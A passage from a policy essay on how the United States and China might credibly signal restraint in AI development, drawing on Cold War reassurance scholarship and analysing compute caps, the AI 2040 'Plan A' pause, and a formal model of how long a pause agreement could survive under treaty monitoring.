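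Giving the accord legal force would fix only some of this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering doing so, but *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A law would be harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge, and a rival could more easily see whether courts enforced it. But if it still required only audits for model safety, a greedy state would still want such a law.

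A binding law could reveal a government's intentions if it put the country at a disadvantage and the government kept it anyway. Suppose a law forced an American company to stop training its best model because the safeguards had failed, while a Chinese competitor was a few months behind. Congress would face great pressure to grant an exemption. If it refused, Beijing would learn that the United States was willing to risk its lead for safety. That would be evidence that the United States was not racing for domination regardless of the danger, although Beijing would also want to know whether the law covered secret government projects.

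### When a company makes the promise

A rival government may not distinguish sharply between American companies and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These military researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

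That habit of mind seems more likely to weaken a company's promise than to strengthen it. If Chinese officials think the American government can take over a company's technology when it wants to, a pledge that binds only the company will not reassure them much. But they might also assume that Washington was behind the promise, which could make it seem more important than it is.

Anthropic's commitment to pause had this weakness and others. The company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them, whether or not its competitors stopped too. In February 2026 it withdrew the unilateral commitment. Anthropic had tied its own hands, in Quek's sense, but it was free to rewrite its own policy.

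The withdrawal does not show that the original promise was insincere. Pausing alone has very low payoff independence, because a cautious company that pauses loses customers and influence if its competitors carry on, and the technology may arrive almost as soon. A sincere company could therefore promise to pause in the hope that others will follow, then drop the promise when they do not, just as a security-seeking state may refuse to disarm alone. An outsider who saw only the withdrawal could not tell that company from one that had never meant to pause.

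To Beijing, the pledge would have been weak evidence even if Anthropic had kept it, because Google and OpenAI would have continued to advance American capabilities and could have sold models to the US government. The episode does show how quickly a company can drop a voluntary promise, which gives a foreign government a reason to discount the next one.

### China's rules at home

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does, but mostly in ways that serve political control. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

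These rules have high payoff independence because the Communist Party benefits from controlling what chatbots say about it whether or not the United States regulates its own chatbots. An American official therefore learns little from the rules about China's aims abroad. A Chinese government would want this control as much if it sought to dominate Asia as if it wanted to be left in peace.

The interim measures also don't cover systems that developers do not offer to the public in China. A company could follow every rule for its public chatbot while building a very different model for the army. Americans would learn more from a Chinese law that covered military and intelligence agencies, though they would still need a way to check that the agencies obeyed it.

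The Chinese rules arguably deserve slightly more weight because they impose costs and delays on Chinese companies, which suggests that Beijing does not put speed above everything else. But this is evidence about its priorities at home. A government that slows down a public product because it fears its own citizens may still hurry to build weapons because it fears a foreign rival or wants to defeat one.

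Suspicion can lead both Washington and Beijing to misread each other's domestic policy. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. Because the outlet belongs to the Communist Party, the accusation is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of its officials' private beliefs. Still, Beijing could easily see an American safety law that also kept out Chinese models as another trade barrier.

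Communism was part of what Americans feared, so Soviet liberalisation directly addressed a source of the conflict. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, mainly fear what the other might do with a powerful lead in AI. A domestic rule would address that fear only if it restricted what the government itself could do with such a lead.

### Rules that bind the state

Patell and Guest set out several such rules for the United States. They are looking for ways to show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained the power to do so. Some of their proposals have little to do with regulating AI companies:

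- Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force against another country. In practice, presidents have often begun limited operations without prior approval and reported to Congress within 48 hours.
- The government could stop hiding AI-derived weapons from most of Congress. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive technology in "special access programs", and for some of these the defence secretary can restrict reports to a handful of legislators and staff.
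- Congress could set a firm deadline for learning about covert operations. Presidents who give no advance notice must now report only in a "timely fashion", which the two branches have interpreted differently.
- Federal agencies could adopt public rules for their own use of AI, with audits whenever someone removes a model's restrictions.

They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. This would address foreign fears much more directly than a general safety audit. They doubt that research on making models follow their specifications would reassure anyone much without a public promise of restraint, because developers and governments want models to follow instructions anyway.

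A requirement to consult Congress before a first strike probably fits the theory of domestic signals best, though Patell and Guest do not assess it this way. A president with no plans to attack gives up little by accepting the requirement, whatever China does. A president planning a surprise attack would have to tell more people about it and give opponents a chance to object. Willingness to accept the requirement would depend more on China's actions if the response window were very short, because even a peaceful president might then worry about losing time while China completed a decisive weapon.

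The details would matter a great deal. In 2011 the executive branch argued that air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits unauthorised military operations to 60 days. A failed 2014 reform bill would have applied to combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might take minutes and put no soldiers in combat, so a president could argue that such a rule did not apply. China would also have to believe that Congress would object to a successful attack on its main rival, which is far from certain.

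Rules written into AI systems have a different weakness, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can often remove its restrictions with a little further training. A foreign government would therefore have to check the copy that the American military actually used, not just a published specification.

All of these measures also face the problem that a state's aims can change after it sends its signal, which Patell and Guest call type shift. Even the same leaders may want more once they have the means to take it. Soviet reform partly eased this worry by changing who could challenge a Soviet leader. Stronger oversight by Congress might help in a similar way, but only if Congress stayed independent after AI had made the president far more powerful.

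An announcement could even frighten the country it was meant to reassure. If Washington suddenly wrote special rules for secret AI weapons, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because new oversight rules would be only weak evidence that the United States was near a decisive advantage. The benefits might not outweigh the risk if Beijing already suspected a breakthrough and saw the new rules as confirmation.

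## Which features actually persuaded Washington

American officials watched the same Soviet moves but reached different conclusions at different times. Reagan changed his mind about Soviet aims in the spring of 1988, and the intelligence agencies followed about a year later. Caspar Weinberger, who ran the Pentagon until November 1987, never changed his mind. Scholars disagree about which signals persuaded Washington, partly because they have studied different people.

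### Costly military steps

Kydd thinks costly military steps were what persuaded Washington. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, he compared the predictions of his reassurance game with American opinion in the Gorbachev years. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, explains that Kydd sampled opinion broadly, from political leaders and analysts to newspaper editorials, rather than following a few officials.

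Kydd found that Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments did little to change American beliefs about Soviet motives. Those beliefs changed when Moscow accepted the "zero option" for medium-range missiles, left Afghanistan, cut its army unilaterally and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Trust rose among liberals and among conservatives such as Reagan and Shultz.

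A sample this broad makes it hard to tell who moved first, or why. An editorial writer in late 1988 might have trusted Moscow more because of the INF Treaty, or because Reagan had stopped calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. Reagan changed his mind half a year before the UN speech and more than a year before the revolutions of 1989, so some of the steps also came too late to explain his change.

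### Reform at home

Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, looked instead at the most important decision-makers under Reagan and Bush. He compared the dates when their view of the Soviet threat changed with the dates of changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics, and found that the changes in domestic politics matched most closely.

Haas found that these leaders came to believe the Cold War was ending once they were convinced that Gorbachev was committed to core liberal ideas and that liberal institutions would probably protect those ideas. Greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not been enough. Institutions mattered because they made reform harder to reverse, since closing an elected parliament is more difficult than rearresting a dissident.

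Some Americans had reason to watch Soviet institutions because they thought the Soviet system itself caused its aggression. Snyder (1988), writing while the reforms were under way, traced Soviet expansionism largely to the Communist Party and the centrally planned economy. Reagan similarly saw Marxist-Leninist ideology as the root of Soviet aggression. Anyone who believed this would see reform of the Party as removing a cause of war, while someone who thought Moscow simply wanted power would learn much less from it.

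It is hard to tell from dates alone which of Gorbachev's actions persuaded Washington, because they came so close together. He signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, publicly confirmed the Afghan withdrawal in February 1988 and published his plans for political reform in May. If American officials changed their beliefs that spring, the timing fits the reforms well, but it fits the withdrawal almost as well.

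### What Reagan noticed and what the analysts counted

Yarhi-Milo also checked the reasons officials gave for changing their minds. The research covered three cases, two from the Cold War and one from Britain in the 1930s, and drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but what they say is useful when dates alone don't show what persuaded them.

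In December 1985, a month after first meeting Gorbachev, Reagan still thought he was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. Gorbachev's acceptance of the American INF proposal in 1987 helped start a gradual rethink by Reagan and Shultz. Two events in the spring of 1988 then persuaded both men:

- The start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan suggested that Moscow had dropped the Brezhnev Doctrine, its claim to a right to use force to keep communist governments in power.
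- The reform proposals for the 19th Party Conference included competitive elections, term limits and independent courts.

The Soviet parliament had not yet enacted those proposals, and most Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Reagan was therefore responding partly to what he expected Gorbachev to do.

Reagan also relied heavily on his personal impression of Gorbachev, formed over four summits. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. Reagan counted this among the "real deeds" from Moscow. Granting a few permits required almost no sacrifice from the Soviet Union, but Reagan had asked for them himself. Neither leader discussed the lists in public, which may also have helped, because it meant Gorbachev could not have been granting the permits for publicity.

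Yarhi-Milo calls information like this vivid. Because it is personal, concrete and emotionally involving, leaders remember it and give it more weight than a table of weapons. This helps explain Reagan's view of Gorbachev, but relying on vivid information is not a reliable way to judge a rival. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain relied on the reassuring reports of his ambassador in Berlin and warned his Cabinet against trusting unofficial sources. Even after Germany annexed Austria that March, he still believed Hitler's aims were limited.

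Gorbachev's actions did not change Weinberger's mind. He wrote in 1990 that the INF Treaty was exactly what Reagan had wanted, but that neither it nor the Afghan withdrawal meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". In 2002 he was still calling Gorbachev a committed communist. If he was judging Gorbachev by his commitment to communism, no cut in missiles or troops could have reassured him.

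There is less evidence on Weinberger than on Reagan. His private papers were still secret when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so the account relies on memoirs and interviews, and a retired official has some reason to appear consistent in those. He had also spent less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz had, and he left office before the treaty was signed. His prior views, his lack of contact and his focus on communism could each explain why he did not change his mind.

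The intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly by military strength. In their joint assessments, the National Intelligence Estimates, they treated Gorbachev's arms proposals as propaganda and his foreign policy as a way to gain time. In late 1987 they still described it as a clever plan to advance communism by appearing accommodating. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Yarhi-Milo attributes this focus on military strength to expertise, since the agencies had spent decades learning to count weapons. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which made Moscow look more hostile.

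After Gorbachev announced troop cuts in December 1988, US intelligence agencies revised their estimates of the military balance only in late 1989, once the cuts had begun. This delay was sensible, because a promised withdrawal removes no tanks from East Germany until it happens. The agencies' slowness to revise their view of Soviet aims is harder to defend, because they rarely treated the Afghan withdrawal or other actions that required sacrifice as evidence. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

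### Leaders who risk their own position

Bowen argues that it matters who suffers for a signal. An authoritarian leader can often shift the hardship onto the population and so risk little personally, but one who angers the army or the party elite may lose power. On this theory, American officials believed a Soviet signal when they could see the leader taking that risk.

Bowen tested the theory on nine Soviet signals sent between 1955 and 1988, and judges that American officials read five of them correctly.

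| Kind of signal | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | SALT I and SALT II negotiations (1969–1979) | Disarmament proposal of May 1955 |
| Troop cuts | 1960, 1988 | 1956 |
| Easing of tension | Helsinki accords (1975) | Austrian State Treaty (1955), Basic Principles Agreement (1972) |

The 1960 case is the most revealing. That January, Nikita Khrushchev announced a unilateral cut of 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers, after little consultation with his generals. The Eisenhower administration largely accepted the figures and recognised that he was taking on his own military.

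However, Washington did not conclude that Soviet intentions had changed. Khrushchev was building up long-range missiles at the same time, and American officials soon went back to worrying about the missiles and the lack of inspections. Eisenhower said that Khrushchev sometimes told the truth, but that there might be "one lie out of twelve truths". The United States offered no cut in return.

So being "read correctly" is a much lower standard than producing the change Reagan went through. Officials could believe a cut was sincere and still think the Soviet leader was hostile. Khrushchev's cut was more than twice as large as Gorbachev's 1988 cut, so size cannot explain why Gorbachev was more reassuring. Khrushchev gave up soldiers while adding the weapons Washington feared most, whereas Gorbachev's cut came after he had given up a class of missiles, begun withdrawing troops from Afghanistan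 and started political reform.

The 1956 troop cut fits the theory less well. When an American envoy suggested in April 1956 that the Soviet military would resist a cut of a million men, Khrushchev replied that the government "would handle its generals". Bowen reads this as willingness to face opposition at home, but an American could just as easily have concluded that Khrushchev was in full control and risked nothing. Washington had also already reduced its own forces and thought Moscow was merely copying it.

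Only one of the nine cases, the 1988 cut, comes from Gorbachev's time, so they cannot show which of his many signals mattered most. They do suggest that observers look for opposition inside the sender's government, which usefully adds to the idea of costly signals.

### Why the most suspicious people move least

Survey experiments can separate causes that occur together in history. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two such experiments on members of the American public. Both used the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who most needed reassurance were the least likely to change their beliefs, so costly signals pushed Americans further apart in their views.

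Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting information that fits one's outlook and looking for flaws in information that does not. Weinberger's reaction to the INF Treaty looks like a good example.

But some polarisation would occur even among people with no such bias. In the earlier invented example, one analyst starts 20 per cent confident that Moscow is security-seeking and a colleague starts at 2 per cent. Each independent Soviet act multiplies both analysts' odds by four.

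| Soviet acts so far | Less suspicious analyst | More suspicious analyst | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 42 |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 55 |
| 3 | 94% | 57% | 37 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 15 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 95% | 4 |

The gap between the two analysts grows for two acts and then closes, although both treat the evidence in exactly the same way. For the same reason, Walsh can expect hawks and doves to converge if a rival keeps sending costly signals, even though a single deal may polarise them. To show bias, a researcher has to check whether the same signal moves some people less than others who started out equally distrustful.

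Bias could prevent convergence altogether. If Weinberger thought a greedy Soviet Union was as likely to sign the INF Treaty as a peaceful one, the treaty would not have changed his odds that the Soviets were peaceful, and neither would any number of similar treaties.

Americans may also discount conciliatory moves in general. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. This could be reasonable caution, but it makes reassurance slow and easy to undo. A state that withdraws ten divisions and later moves one forward may lose most of the trust it gained.

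Public opinion is an imperfect guide to what officials think, because officials know more and have advisers. But Weinberger and the intelligence agencies had far more information than any survey respondent, and they still changed their minds slowly or not at all.

### Can all four accounts be right?

The four accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different beliefs.

| Account | Whose beliefs | What those people were judging | What seems to have moved them |
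|---|---|---|---|
| Kydd | Politicians, analysts and newspapers | Soviet motives | Costly military steps |
| Haas | Top leaders under Reagan and Bush | Whether the Cold War was ending | Liberal reform backed by institutions |
| Yarhi-Milo | Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger, and the intelligence agencies | Long-term Soviet aims | Vivid evidence and personal theories for leaders, military strength for agencies |
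| Bowen | American officials from 1955 to 1988 | Whether a particular signal was sincere | Political risk to the Soviet leader |

Military steps and reform probably reinforced each other. In 1987 an official could explain the INF Treaty by saying that Moscow was short of money. That became harder once Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, which saved no money and could weaken his own party. Reform may have changed how officials interpreted a treaty he had already signed. Reagan's views shifted gradually in 1987 and more firmly in 1988, which is consistent with this effect but does not prove it.

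A single case cannot show how much each feature contributed, because nobody can observe a Soviet Union that signed the INF Treaty but did not reform, or one that reformed but kept its missiles. Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut offers a rough comparison, since it was a military step without deep reform, but the Berlin crisis and the missile build-up complicate it. The outcome also depended on who was in office, and the same signals might have had far less effect if Weinberger had been president.

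A rival can believe a signal and still not respond as the sender hopes. Walsh points out that the United States was willing to restructure NATO to reassure Moscow but offered only small amounts of economic aid, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union. President Bush and the Democrats in Congress agreed on political cooperation, but Bush blocked the larger sums of aid that the Democrats wanted.

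### A five-question test

The five features can serve as a test for any reassurance signal, including one about AI. The thresholds below are judgements based on the Soviet evidence, not an established scale.

| Question | Weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: would a greedy state lose more by this than a security-seeking one? | Both would do it about equally readily | A greedy state would lose more, but might still do it as a bluff or to save money | A greedy state would give up something it needs to exploit its rival |
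| Irreversibility: how long would undoing it take, compared with the time the rival needs to respond? | The sender could undo it almost at once | The rival would get some warning, but perhaps not enough | The rival could notice and respond in time |
| Asymmetry: does the sender give up more than it receives, or what most threatened the rival? | Neither | It gives up more than it receives, but keeps much of what the rival fears | It gives up most of what the rival fears |
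| Verifiability: how far can the rival check for itself? | It must take the sender's word | It can check declared sites but could miss serious cheating elsewhere | It would probably detect any cheating large enough to matter |
| Consistency: does the step fit with domestic change? | Nothing relevant changes at home | Policy at home fits, but a greedy government might want it too | New laws or institutions restrain the government itself |

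Three Soviet signals show how the scale works. The troop cuts are rated as they stood in late 1989.

| Question | Test halt, 1985–87 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Troop cuts announced in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak at first, then partial | Partial | Partial |
| Irreversibility | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Asymmetry | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Verifiability | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Consistency | Weak at first, then partial | Partial | Strong |

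Some of these ratings are debatable. The INF Treaty gets only "partial" for cost because it also removed American missiles that even a greedy leader would have wanted gone. The test halt is rated weak on irreversibility, even though ending it did the United States little harm.

Sacrifice and consistency with domestic change have the best historical support. Kydd found that opinion followed steps that required real sacrifice, not proposals that required little. Haas and Yarhi-Milo found that domestic reform helped change top leaders' minds. Asymmetry has decent support from the contrast between 1960, when Moscow kept building the missiles that Washington feared, and 1987, when it gave up a whole class of them.

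The case for verifiability and irreversibility depends more on logic, because none of the four accounts tests either feature separately. The best evidence for verifiability is that the United States did not revise its estimates of the military balance until the troop cuts were under way, and the best evidence for irreversibility is that American leaders wanted to see institutions protecting Gorbachev's reforms. The United States could survive being wrong about a few hundred tanks, but either feature could still matter much more if a secret violation might decide the contest.

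The ratings shouldn't simply be added up, because strength in one feature doesn't necessarily make up for weakness in another. A weak rating for verifiability undermines a strong one for cost, because a greedy state gives up nothing by only pretending to take a step. Consistency with domestic change is less essential, since a destroyed missile is gone whatever happens at home, but without that consistency a suspicious official can more easily explain the destruction away.

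## Caps on compute

A compute cap looks more like the arms cuts of the 1980s than most other proposed signals of AI restraint do, because it limits physical things that a rival can try to count. But the phrase covers three rather different promises:

- A limit on each training run restricts how much computation a developer can use to produce one model. The country keeps all its chips.
- A limit on chips in operation restricts how many a country or company can run, whatever it runs on them.
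- A limit on chips made or bought restricts how fast the stock grows but leaves existing chips alone.

A country could keep the promise about training runs while doubling its stock of chips twice a year. It would not be training anything dangerous, but each delivery of chips would shorten the time it needed to train a dangerous model if it broke the promise.

### What people have proposed

The most detailed proposal is "Plan A", in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). It is a story about the future, meant as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade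 instead of a single year.

Plan A combines all three limits. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its compute and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. Buteau adds in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan limits new compute and auctions permits for it. The plan rules out a permanent pause on the expectation that it would eventually collapse, perhaps restarting the race in worse conditions. A longer pause also gives a secret project more time to succeed.

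One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would make decisions together. This is a real gap, because a government that finds an undeclared data centre needs to know what it can do next, and so does the government that built it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe AI. The paper lists the loss of the American lead as one of the treaty's drawbacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that limits of this kind stand in for safety, which is harder to measure.

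The thresholds in such treaties can be very low. Under *Article V chip consolidation*, a draft treaty text with a similar approach, governments could require owners to report any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running for a year could do about two-thirds of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something much looser. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but said this did not mean halting training. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and said the United States should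 keep its export controls while it talked to China.

The November essay also proposed a legal waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Both steps slow the company down without limiting how many chips it owns.

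Observers have been quick to look for a selfish motive. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic's idea of a pause depended on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, and discussed it alongside the safety narrative the company had built over the years. Chinese officials could well be even more suspicious of an American slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, because it would look as if the United States was slowing down only after making sure that nobody could catch up.

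### How long a cheat would need to catch up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes whether a pause could last. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that both stop improving their AI when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly restarts, its catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the level of the leader, which is still paused. The leader's response window is that catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

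The follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. It also learns from the leader, through what Gan calls diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If *a* stays constant, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower therefore takes longer than the original lead to catch up. A follower that is six months behind and gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion needs about 12 months.

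In the full model, *a* grows because the follower keeps adding chips and better models speed up research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. The other settings come largely from the AI Futures Project's estimates. With these settings, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, and 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

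A follower that waits a year before cheating starts from the same models but has four times as many chips, so it catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

During an AI pause, a country can keep buying chips to serve its customers. The same chips can later train a forbidden model, so each month of honest compliance shortens the time it would need to cheat. By contrast, Moscow destroyed its SS-20s under the INF Treaty, and three years of compliance brought it no closer to having them again.

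Suppose two equal countries have both paused, and a secret project in one of them would need 12 months at full speed to gain a decisive lead if it began on the first day of the pause. If it begins a year later, when research capacity has doubled and is still growing, it needs 7.0 months. If it begins after two years, it needs 3.9 months.

### Monitoring has to deter cheating and be worth the price

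A response window helps a country only if it notices the cheating in time. Gan models monitoring as a rate, *m*, the expected number of findings per month while a secret project is running. More monitoring catches cheating sooner but costs both countries more.

Four payoffs determine how much monitoring the agreement needs and how much the two countries will buy. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth 4 more, which the two share equally if neither breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

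| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the rival detects cheating within the window, *w*, it restarts and both countries race, so the cheating country gets 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−*mw*), and cheating is no longer attractive when that chance is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 68 per cent, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.

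Monitoring also has to be worth buying. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Putting the two limits together gives

0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 0.056

A value of *m* can satisfy both conditions only if the window is at least 6.89 months. In this example the leader can restart immediately, so the window equals the catch-up time.

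| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The limits cross at month 18.9. After that inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

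Even before then, the agreement might not reassure anyone much. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating has a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what cooperation is worth. A government could accept the weaker standard if it was sure of its rival's payoffs, but probably not if it feared domination and suspected that its rival wanted control more than the model assumes.

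Racing also remains a stable outcome in the model even when an agreement is possible. If each country expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone, so both still need some initial trust.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and Gan warns against reading the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The factors that shift the dates are more useful to examine.

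| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do equal safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
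| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The row on equal compute is the most troubling for a US-Chinese agreement. A follower six months behind with the same research capacity as the leader does not rely on diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If China closed the gap in chips, an agreement might not be possible unless monitoring were much cheaper from the start.

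The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. But the leader is buying chips too, so if its secret project would need to cover 12 months of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond also shrinks, and the agreement fails at month 12.4. This case is arguably more important for reassurance, because the weaker country has more reason to fear being left behind.

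In the model, being overtaken is a serious loss even if it is temporary. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the final level of capability first. A government that cared only about finishing first would have little to fear from this cheating. The model fits better if a country could use a short lead immediately, for example to disable its rival's computers.

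The agreement can fail if AI is assumed to be either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The AI Futures Project's scenario is much grimmer than the payoffs above, and in Gan's simulation of it a race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The leader would then rather let a cheat win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. But if racing carries only a 28 per cent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately at the usual monitoring cost.

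In the model, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. The model leaves out Coe and Vaynman's worry that inspectors may learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Including this risk would reduce what each country would accept and bring the end date forward. The model also omits false alarms, which could end an agreement that nobody had broken. Regular renewals might help, since a country that hopes for future cooperation has more to lose by cheating.

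Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, which extends far past any date in the table. It could still work, because the catch-up time changes only while research compute keeps growing. If neither country added chips, the catch-up time would stay roughly the same. The limits on new compute may matter more to Plan A than the pause on training.

### Better algorithms

A cap on computation restrains AI only if the computation needed to train a model of a given ability stays roughly constant. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years under a fixed cap, a developer could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computation at the start. Over the five years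 of Plan A's pause, the factor would be about 180.

The pace is probably faster now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors.

Small hidden data centres would become more dangerous over time. According to *Article V chip consolidation*, intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size could complete a training run as large as GPT-4's, which outsiders estimate at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in roughly two months. GPT-4 is an old model, but better methods would get more out of the same computation every year.

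The simplest way to account for improving methods is to lower the cap on a schedule. A government could do that, but it would have to guess how fast methods were improving and accept a tighter limit each time. Companies would press harder for exemptions as the limit began to affect ordinary products.

Another reply is to restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. But new methods can spread in a conversation. A reader of *AI 2040* commented that Plan A's limits on large clusters may not be enough if researchers can keep exchanging ideas.

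Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap on research compute should also slow improvement in algorithms. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes restricting research compute in layers instead of stopping everything at once, arguing that pauses do not gain the most time when AI is at its most critical levels. But under Gan's assumptions, halving research compute slows progress by only about 29 per cent. If new methods depend on compute this weakly, a cap would have to be severe to slow them much.

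AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. This argument fits a follower that gets most of its progress from diffusion, as in Gan's main example, much better than it would fit a China with strong research of its own.

None of these replies fully answers the objection. If a country's compute doubles every six months, and better methods work like extra chips and double the value of that compute over the same period, its effective compute doubles every three months. In Gan's example, the agreement would then end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A cap can still gain time, but less than one would estimate from the number of chips alone.

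### Scrapping chips, or leaving them within a rival's reach

A government could shred its AI chips in front of foreign witnesses, much as Soviet crews destroyed their missiles, but this would achieve less than it seems to. If the United States destroyed half its chips, American research would slow by about 29 per cent under Gan's assumptions. If the country's purchases kept doubling its stock every six months, it would replace the lost chips in six months.

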